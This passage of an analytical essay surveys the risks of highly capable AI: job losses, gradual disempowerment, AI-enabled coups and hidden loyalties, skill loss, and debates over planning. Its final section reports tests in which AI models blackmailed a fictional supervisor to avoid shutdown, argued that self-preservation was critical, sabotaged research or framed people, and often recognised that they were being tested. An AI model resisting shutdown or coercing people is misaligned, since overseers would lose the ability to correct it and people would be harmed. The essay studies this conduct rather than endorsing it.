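These results are compatible. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales manager isn't counted among young programmers, but isn't unemployed either. The graduate may still be worse off, because the new job may pay less or offer little chance of advancement.

European evidence is also mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14% since 2022, although total employment in the most exposed occupations rose. Eurofound, an EU agency, found that hiring had slowed about equally for people under 30 and people aged 30 to 49. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed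 occupations, but that firms using AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

AI has probably made it harder to get a first job in some occupations, without so far reducing the number of jobs overall. Thompson and colleagues explain that the wider effects could take a long time because automation has to be cheap as well as technically possible. They cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, human labour would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

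None of this answers Russell's question about machines that can do everything. The history of new jobs doesn't either, because it comes entirely from a time when people could do many things that machines couldn't. If Restrepo is right about how change will arrive, a calm job market today is also poor evidence about the future. In his model, firms automate gradually while compute is scarce, and total wages rise along the way. But if compute is plentiful and only know-how is missing, firms automate a job as soon as somebody finds out how, and pay can drop suddenly.

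In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues compared, Altman and Dalio also disagree about whether the labour market will correct itself without government help. Restrepo suggests that governments could tax the owners of compute and pay everyone an income, or treat compute as a public resource and share the returns. Either policy could replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the government to keep paying.

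### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think this dependence is the greater danger. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This second reason is easy to miss because it has always been there. It disappears once AI can do the work, and deliberate control becomes harder too, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs has no effect.

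In the economy, a company that has a person check every decision will lose to one that lets AI decide faster, so competition pushes even managers who would prefer to keep people in charge to hand over more and more decisions. Wages now make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%. Companies grow and sell coffee because the people who drink it have money, and most of them earn it by working. As wages shrink as a share of output, more production goes to whoever has the money instead, such as businesses run by AI that want chips and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well on investments or state payments but no longer decide much. In a worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

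Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen after a period of rising pay. They include a simplified model in which wages grow while machines take over some tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do all of them.

Their argument about culture begins with the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read and watch, ideas could spread because they suit those systems, and that limit would weaken. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in later models' training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines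 of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people spread it because they found it funny or alarming. The example shows that such a loop can exist, but not that it would drift far from what people want.

The argument is strongest for the state, because some governments already need their people less than others do. States have depended on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is a large part of why governments built schools and extended the vote, and that mass education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. "Rentier states" instead live on income such as oil revenue, and their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of anyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Unlike any oil state so far, it might also have AI to do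 the work of its police and civil servants.

Some evidence points the other way. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so established institutions can survive a windfall. Retired people do little paid work in most rich countries, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Other voters still have influence too. Republicans lost control of the US Congress in November 2026, partly because of frustration with the cost of living, according to the Los Angeles Times. But Norway still needs its people to work, and retired people live alongside millions of workers who expect to retire one day. These cases show that votes matter when a country needs most of its people to work, but there are no examples of a country that needs hardly any of them to.

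Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society may not be able to correct the failures of another. If the economy stops serving people, the state can redistribute income, but they think this would only move the problem to the state. A government that relies on taxing its citizens needs them to be productive. If it instead paid them all an income, they would depend on it, which would give it power over them. The links between institutions can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could similarly pay to make the change seem normal.

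All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. It is close to the gradual handover that Butler described in 1863.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in this story hardly fight back and that every feedback loop in it makes things worse. He argues that people have always met new technologies with bargaining, opposition and conflict, and that they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can bring it down, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of being replaced by AI could change laws and politics long before AI can replace most people. He therefore thinks a serious social conflict is more plausible than a quiet decline.

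This is a good objection to the prediction that people will give up their influence without a struggle. It is weaker evidence about who would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but think companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. A general strike in 2026 would stop most companies within days, but after full automation they could keep running without the strikers. Jedlička's objection is therefore most reassuring if people resist early, while their work still gives them bargaining power. The conflict itself could also be very harmful.

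### Power without followers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Kulveit and colleagues note that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that commands them no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and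 use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

Solving the control problem makes this danger worse, because a perfectly obedient machine would fire on a crowd when a soldier might refuse. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check systems for hidden loyalties. Both proposals are sensible, but an AI that can refuse is no longer completely obedient, and someone has to decide which orders are illegitimate. If a president declares an emergency and postpones an election, soldiers' judgement currently matters. With automated forces, the decision might rest with whoever wrote the machines' rules years earlier.

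Competition between companies and countries is the main reason to doubt that a small group could take over. Rivals would also have capable AI, and in 2026 several companies have systems of roughly similar strength. But this protects people only while the gaps stay small, and a lead of a few months could grow into a large one if AI speeds up AI research. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so the argument that a small group could do so is based on how past coups succeeded or failed and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

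Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars or redistribution interrupt it. They think this was wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. When there aren't enough workers to use them, each extra hammer is worth less, and the workers become more valuable. If machines can do the workers' part as well, this limit on inequality disappears, and they think Piketty will probably be right about the future. Thompson and colleagues add that the shareholders of AI companies could turn such wealth into overwhelming political power, and might then have little reason to allow the taxes that would support everyone else.

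Smaller groups could misuse obedient machines too, for example to attack computer networks or design a new disease. LeCun is not very worried about this. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he said people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. This is a reasonable answer for manipulation and many cyberattacks, because a filter that misses one message in a thousand is still good. It is much less reassuring about engineered diseases, since a single failure could kill millions of people.

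### Losing skills and losing purpose

Russell believes people will also become less able to take control back. In November 2026 he told NDTV that as people hand over their thinking, their own abilities will "tend to atrophy", making them depend on AI even more. He expects this to end in the "cognitive enfeeblement of the human race". The available evidence covers only the first step of this prediction.

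*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Students who practised with a version designed to give hints instead of answers did even better in practice and largely avoided the loss on the exam.

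Experienced professionals may also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

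People often lose skills when a tool does the job well, as most sailors have with navigating by the stars, and the loss is usually worth it. But people who let AI do their reasoning may also lose the ability to notice and correct its mistakes. The Turkish results suggest that this depends on how people design and use the tool. They also suggest why people may not choose the better design, since students in a hurry generally want the answer.

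The gap in youth employment suggests a slower way that skills could be lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers had lost ground in occupations based on knowledge that can be taught from books, while experienced workers had gained in occupations that depend on knowledge acquired through practice and mentoring. A law firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now, but in fifteen years it may have nobody who learned to run a difficult case by helping with easier ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effect to begin even earlier, because people have less reason to train for work they think machines will soon do.

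The economist John Maynard Keynes took the worry about too much leisure seriously in 1930. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people would work perhaps fifteen hours a week. He thought people would find it hard to learn to use the free time because they had been trained for so long to strive and not to enjoy. Keynes was about right about living standards but badly wrong about hours. When people could choose, they mostly took more income over more leisure, or found that they liked to work.

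Restrepo worries that people will no longer be needed. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that with AGI it would hardly be affected. Work would then no longer give people the sense that others would miss them. Thompson and colleagues add that many people want work for its own sake once they have met their basic needs, so full automation could take away something that higher output doesn't replace.

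Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he argues that good enough technology could make many leisure activities unnecessary too. People exercise partly to stay healthy, for example, and a pill might do that better. He still thinks life could be very good, with pleasure, beauty and goals that people set for themselves, as they do in games. Chess offers some support for this, since people still play and watch it almost thirty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But most chess players have other people who need them, and it is not clear that games would be enough for someone nobody needed.

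Loss of purpose is probably the easiest of the harms discussed here to live with. Many retired people with good pensions already live happily without paid work, and those who get bored can volunteer or learn an instrument. People who have lost both their income and their political influence have far fewer options.

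## Arguments for and against planning for success

The basic reason to plan for success before it arrives is that many of these harms would be easier to prevent than to undo. Workers can strike against their replacement only while companies still need them, and engineers can redesign a machine only while they still control it. Critics answer that planning is premature or impossible, and some think it makes matters worse.

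### What planning would mean

Planning for success means doing research and settling rules before the systems exist. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drew up an early research plan, which followed a 2009 panel on the subject, and nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. They divided the technical work into four problems. A hypothetical robot that gives hospital patients their medicine shows how these differ:

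- Verification: can engineers prove that the robot never exceeds the dose limit in its instructions?
- Validity: is that limit the right one, for example for children?
- Security: can an outsider tamper with the robot?
- Control: if the robot turns out to be wrong anyway, can a nurse stop it and can engineers fix it?

The plan also covered economics and law, where agreement may take longer than the technical work. Russell and colleagues write that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States each year, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits instead of being thanked for the 20,000 lives saved.

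Russell now also wants companies to have to show that a system is safe before they release it. In September 2026 he told NDTV that merely slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He thinks Amodei's pacing proposal really asks for such a precondition too. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under similar rules. Engineers know how to test a wing, but nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable neural network will stay under control. A strict precondition would therefore in effect ban the release of such systems until somebody finds out how to do this.

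### Aliens, atoms and mistakes that last

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls a talk he gave in November 2013 to a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would reach Earth in 30 to 50 years. He thought "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the reaction, yet people had barely reacted to the prospect of superintelligent AI. For a later talk he turned this into an email exchange in which the aliens send their warning and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. In a version he published in The Independent in 2014 with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here and promises to leave the lights on.

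The comparison with an alien arrival works well against people who would do nothing because they can't predict what superintelligence would be like. Governments would prepare for the aliens without knowing what they wanted. But the aliens have given a date, which no one can do for AI. They are also coming whatever people do, whereas superintelligence will arrive only if somebody builds it. Russell makes this second point himself, and it strengthens the case for planning because it gives people more to decide, including whether to build superintelligence at all.

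Some researchers doubted that superhuman AI would ever arrive. According to a 2016 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

Russell's favourite warning against assuming that AI research will fail comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in London the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which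 each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Russell concludes that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity when our future is at stake. He compares AI researchers who deny that they can succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and tells the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

The story shows that an eminent expert's "never" is weak evidence. It doesn't show that success in AI is close, because other confident predictions, such as Simon's about chess, were too optimistic. Russell also exaggerates when he writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours. Szilard didn't yet know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Chemists didn't discover that uranium splits until December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years after that. The nine years between the idea and the reactor are a more useful lesson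 for planners than the single day. Szilard used some of that time to file a secret patent. In 1939 his experiment detected the neutrons he was looking for, and he went home with little doubt that "the world was headed for grief", a remark Russell quotes in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*.

Planning matters most when a mistake can't be undone. Countries banned CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators, after scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has largely recovered. Russell told NDTV that this shows countries can cooperate against a shared danger. But people could notice that danger late and still reverse the damage. He doubts that AI would give them the same chance, because a system planning to take control would have no reason to cause a small disaster that led governments to shut down the industry. It would wait until the damage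 was permanent. This argument applies only to systems clever enough to plan that way, and cruder ones may well cause smaller disasters first.

Even a disaster that people survive can deprive them of a technology's benefits. Russell notes that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. High construction costs also contributed to the slowdown, but someone who cares mainly about cures and economic growth still has good reason to want the first very capable AI systems to be safe.

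### What the odds can tell us

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Russell and colleagues make a similar point about home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a programme of safety research costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk that success ends in catastrophe. For the size of the loss, take Russell's estimate of what success would be worth, which he gives as $13,500 trillion in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019). This counts only the benefits people would miss, and leaves out their lives. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the programme, then

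expected benefit = *p* × 0.1 × $13,500 trillion

One could set *p* to 5%, the median researcher's estimate in a survey cited in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The other values below come from Price, who was writing about space flight and aviation.

| Chance of catastrophe | Source of the number | Expected benefit | Benefit for each dollar spent |
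|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median AI researcher in a survey | $67.5 trillion | $675 |
| 1 in 100 | NASA engineers, for a space shuttle launch | $13.5 trillion | $135 |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers, for the same launch | $13.5 billion | 14 cents |
| 1 in 10 million | Serious accidents per commercial flight | $135 million | About a tenth of a cent |

The programme is worth its cost if *p* is above 1 in 13,500. It would be well worth it at the NASA engineers' estimate but a waste at the managers', although both groups were estimating the risk for the same machine.

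Price recounts that engineers who had worked on the booster rockets of the shuttle *Challenger* warned in January 1986 that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials pressed for a launch, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers had been roughly right about the risk. Nobody will have a record like that to check a guess about superintelligence against.

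If we average the guesses, the highest one largely determines the result. Someone who is 99% sure that the managers' number is right for AI, and gives the engineers' number a 1% chance, gets an average risk of about 1 in 9,100, which is still enough to justify the programme. Giving the highest guess this much influence seems reasonable when it comes from a person who built the seals, but less so when anyone can supply one.

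Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger promises his victim an enormous reward tomorrow in return for the victim's wallet today. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Price replies that people in AI are not in this position, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. He adds that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed numbers, since doing nothing is a choice too. He is right about that, but the argument then depends on how much the experts know. Wilks doubts that people can estimate huge but very unlikely disasters well, and points out that they have handled global warming badly, although it is much more probable.

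The tenth in the formula is also a guess, and it is a bigger problem than *p*. Suppose that *p* is 5%, and that the programme has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk but a 40% chance of adding a tenth, perhaps by speeding up a race. Its expected benefit is then $13.5 trillion, but if the odds are reversed, that becomes an expected cost of the same size. Nobody can reliably tell 60% from 40% here, and higher stakes make both results larger without making either more likely. So the calculation is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't help much in choosing a plan. It does favour cheap measures that are unlikely to backfire, such as finding out how present systems fail.

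### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most famous reason for not planning yet. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison the next year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

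People usually remember Ng's remark about Mars as a joke about how far away the danger is, but he also made a more practical point in the interview. He could imagine colonists on Mars one day dying of pollution, which he agreed would be terrible, but he didn't see how anyone could work on the problem productively now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off, and he was more worried about people losing their jobs.

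Russell answers that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. In 2019 he guessed that superintelligence was about 80 years away. If he was right and making it safe takes 30 years, people could have waited another 50 years to start. But if it arrives in 15 years, they needed to start 15 years ago. Russell also thinks Ng's comparison makes the project sound fanciful, when companies are already spending huge sums on it. He prefers to compare it to moving the human race to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

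Ng's forecast has held up poorly. His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and were still far worse than human translators. Machines still need much more text than people do, but the gap in quality has mostly closed. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI does a growing share of the research that produces new AI. Success could still take decades, because the systems remain weak at some things that people find easy. But a government that assumes success is centuries away would now be taking a very large risk. Ng's practical point doesn't depend on when success comes, and it needs a separate answer.

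### Planning for machines nobody understands

The economist Robin Hanson developed that point in a 2020 review titled *Russell's Human Compatible*. He thought Russell was asking for a new foundation for most of AI while knowing very little about what future systems would look like. If they turned out to be many small services, each with little scope to act on the world, most of Russell's worries would not apply. Hanson compared the warning to hearing about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when a wise king who believed it could have done almost nothing useful. In such cases, Hanson argued, it is usually best to build up general resources and wait. Engineers have almost always waited until they had a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing. People who regard AI as a normal technology tend to agree.

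The history of Russell's proposal gives Hanson some support. Russell designed assistance games to replace machines with fixed objectives, but companies then built the leading systems by training them to imitate people, so a good deal of careful planning went into a kind of machine that they did not build.

Other parts of the planning have lasted better. The 2015 research plan covered whether engineers could prove properties of a system, protect it from intruders and stop it when it went wrong, and these questions apply to a chatbot as much as to a robot. Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, suggested that researchers who found superintelligence too hard to study should start with personal assistants and smart homes, and with simulations in which disasters could do no damage. Rules also depend less than research on how a system is designed. An aviation authority can require evidence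 that a plane is safe without knowing how many engines it will have. Russell adds that rules take a long time to agree on, especially between countries, while commercial and military pressure against them keeps growing.

Hanson's argument was also partly about timing. He expected people to learn slowly, but to know much more by about ten years before the systems arrived. Szilard could name the metal in a nuclear bomb in 1939, which nobody could have done in 1500. AI researchers in 2026 are probably closer to Szilard, because they can run experiments on capable systems, and the dangerous ones may well be developed directly from these. Hanson's reasoning was fairly strong in 2015 and has become weaker each year since, although someone who expects another complete change of design could still apply it.

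### Planning for something nobody can define

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. If he is right, "the day machines become smarter than us" does not describe a definite event that we could plan for.

A definition of superintelligence that includes a fast search program is too loose to be useful for planning. Bostrom suggested that IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would be at least weakly superintelligent if someone extended it to contain the whole Library of Congress, since it would know more and think faster than any person. Wilks replied that Watson used very shallow techniques and understood none of the text it searched. He thought it won largely because it could press the buzzer sooner than its human opponents.

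Russell responds to Kelly by pointing out that chimpanzees are probably better than humans at remembering short sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would therefore be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because we let them. A machine could likewise be worse than people at some things and still be able to take control.

This shows that the danger doesn't depend on a definition, but a law does. Suppose a government requires outside inspectors "once AI exceeds human intelligence". A company could avoid the inspectors for years by pointing to a simple task its system can't do, such as folding laundry. A better law would name particular abilities, such as running a long project without supervision, copying itself to other computers or designing a virus. Drug regulators similarly ask for evidence about particular effects, without needing a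 definition of health. Kelly's objection therefore still applies to plans with a single trigger, and the unevenness of today's systems has made it more convincing, but it is a weak argument against planning in general.

### Attention to present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, sees talk of extinction as a diversion. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should focus on the harm AI already does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in *Nature* that year made much the same case. The harms they have in mind include biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy, all of which have identifiable victims.

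These victims often have less power than the people who worry about the future. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that treating extinction as the most important risk reflects the fears of wealthy countries and overlooks harms such as the misinformation Kenya has already suffered. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from nearer problems, though the Lords accepted that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

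Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely and how serious various outcomes were.

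In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of a distraction effect. The third experiment found a smaller rise of 0.12, which could have been chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. One result in the second experiment did fit the critics' view. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe.

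This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop the public from worrying about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a foundation with $10 million for AI gives $4 million to research on loss of control, it has $6 million left for everything else, even if its directors still worry about bias. The critics would be wrong only if the $4 million would otherwise have gone to something unrelated, such as malaria, or if the warnings had attracted it as new money. Nobody seems to have traced the money carefully enough to know whether either is the case.

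Some work helps with both kinds of harm. For example, an independent inspector with access to a company's systems could look for racial bias and for signs that the systems deceive users. Price recommends treating the two kinds of harm together, because the same regulators will have to deal with both and early decisions may limit later ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make other catastrophes more likely. Misinformation, for instance, might prevent a country from agreeing on how to respond to a pandemic. But when a legislature has time for only one bill, it may have to choose between the two problems, and the objection still stands.

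### Warnings from the companies themselves

Critics also argue that the warnings serve AI companies' interests. *Nature*'s editorial said that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Gebru has noted that some of the people issuing the warnings have also invested heavily in AI companies. A firm that tells the public its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful, and it can present itself as the responsible party that should help write the rules.

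In a September 2026 interview with NDTV, Russell rejected the objection that warnings about AI are financially motivated. In 1951, when Turing said he expected machines to take control, there were no technology companies he could have invested in. Altman warned about extinction before OpenAI existed. More than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies had also signed a letter about the dangers, which Russell thinks people should take at face value.

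The point about Turing shows that companies did not invent the worry to sell AI, though it doesn't tell us how they use the worry now. The point about Altman is weaker, because he issued those warnings in 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. The researchers are better evidence, although many of them own shares in the companies they work for. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that academics and others with no such financial interest have signed similar statements.

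A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to do so. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The sensible response is to discount what the AI companies say and look at the arguments, most of which come from people like Wiener and Good, who had nothing to sell.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that the warnings haven't hurt the companies. In the same interview, Russell joked that the companies are telling governments that their plan may well kill everyone and asking to be stopped, and that governments reply by offering a tax break and a data centre. He meant this as a complaint about governments, but it also supports the critics. If warnings of extinction bring tax breaks, a company has little to lose by issuing them, whether or not it believes them. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports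 rules that would cost it money and that it couldn't easily write for itself.

### Planning as a way of hastening success

The last objection is that people who plan for success help to bring it about, because they treat it as inevitable and so give everyone a reason to get there first. Amadori and colleagues describe this pattern among people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. These people often hope for a peaceful outcome but believe it depends on staying ahead. Russell himself wrote in 2019 that the march towards superhuman intelligence seemed unstoppable.

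Szilard's later career is a disturbing precedent. He understood the danger of nuclear weapons earlier than almost anyone, and in 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build them. The letter helped to start the American programme that produced the bomb, but Germany never came close to building one.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the boom then caused the worry.

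This is probably right about public warnings, but it doesn't clear safety research. ChatGPT depended on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. Amadori and colleagues call it one of the breakthroughs that made conversational AI possible. Researchers who wanted AI to do what people intend, including Paul Christiano, did much of the early work on it. The method did make the systems better behaved, and someone else might have developed it soon afterwards. But if ChatGPT set off the boom, people planning for safe AI helped cause it. The past decade has strengthened this objection more than any of the others.

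How much planning speeds up AI development depends on the plan. Research that makes a system more obedient usually makes it more useful, and so easier to sell. Preconditions for release slow development down, and they don't assume that success is inevitable, since a company that can't meet them has to wait. Russell used to doubt that governments could go much further than this. The Next Web quotes him as writing in *Human Compatible* that a ban on AI research would be neither enforceable nor effective. But he has long argued that scientists can hold back when they choose to. His example is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments with DNA, and he notes that there are also limits on altering the genes that people pass on to their children.

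Those limits have mostly held. A Chinese scientist broke them in 2018 by editing the genes of human embryos that became children, and he went to prison. But there was never much money in designing babies, while companies and governments expect general-purpose AI to bring enormous wealth and power. Limits on AI would have to hold against far more pressure than the biologists faced, and in more than one country at once.

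## Whether capable systems accept correction

Limits on AI would matter less if people could always correct a system after releasing it. They could stop the harm from a wrong objective as soon as they noticed it, then repair the system and try again. In theory, a capable planner has a reason to prevent correction, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. Since 2025, researchers have been testing what real systems do when people try to replace them or switch them off.

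In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) writes that people should want such a system to shut down when asked, not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, since a system that did nothing would meet the other two. Thorstad is a philosopher who thinks the arguments for existential risk from AI need much more support, and his reading of the evidence is a good statement of the sceptical side.

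### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. They showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Other companies' models sometimes behaved in similar ways, and The Jerusalem Post reports that they frequently disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm.

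*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, includes some of the reasoning that led to such threats. In one case, a model whose main goal was to serve American interests reasoned that decommissioning would permanently end its ability to do so, and that it therefore had to act. This is very close to Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

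But a goal can't explain every case. In another version of the test, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no specific goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail in some runs. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so replacing them must be a mistake. Others distrusted the emails' description of the new system, or declared that self-preservation was critical. This is the study's best evidence for a drive to survive, although the researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

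The scenario was also very artificial. Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, a post by an AI company that ran its own version of the test, points out that Anthropic's prompt ruled out every alternative, such as appealing to the chief executive. Scale got notably different results. Claude Opus 4 recognised Scale's first draft as a test without any hint, and did so again after Scale changed all the names. It stopped mentioning a test only after Scale added more ordinary emails and made the incriminating ones subtler. Anthropic's version asked the model to consider whether it was being tested, and 65% of the time it concluded that it was.

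The Jerusalem Post reports that the models behaved worse when they believed the situation was real. This is evidence against the sceptical reading that they were only playing along with a story, since one would then expect the reverse. It isn't decisive, because the researchers couldn't control what each model believed. A model that was already heading towards blackmail may also have been more likely to write that the situation was real.

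Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the models were imitating stories. They first considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test Claude acted on its own with tools. They think that Claude, lacking relevant training, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it much the way science fiction stories do.

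Two of their results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were playing another character. Training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A large set of such stories, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

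The team then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The last column below is the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text, often a short word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
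| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these explained examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

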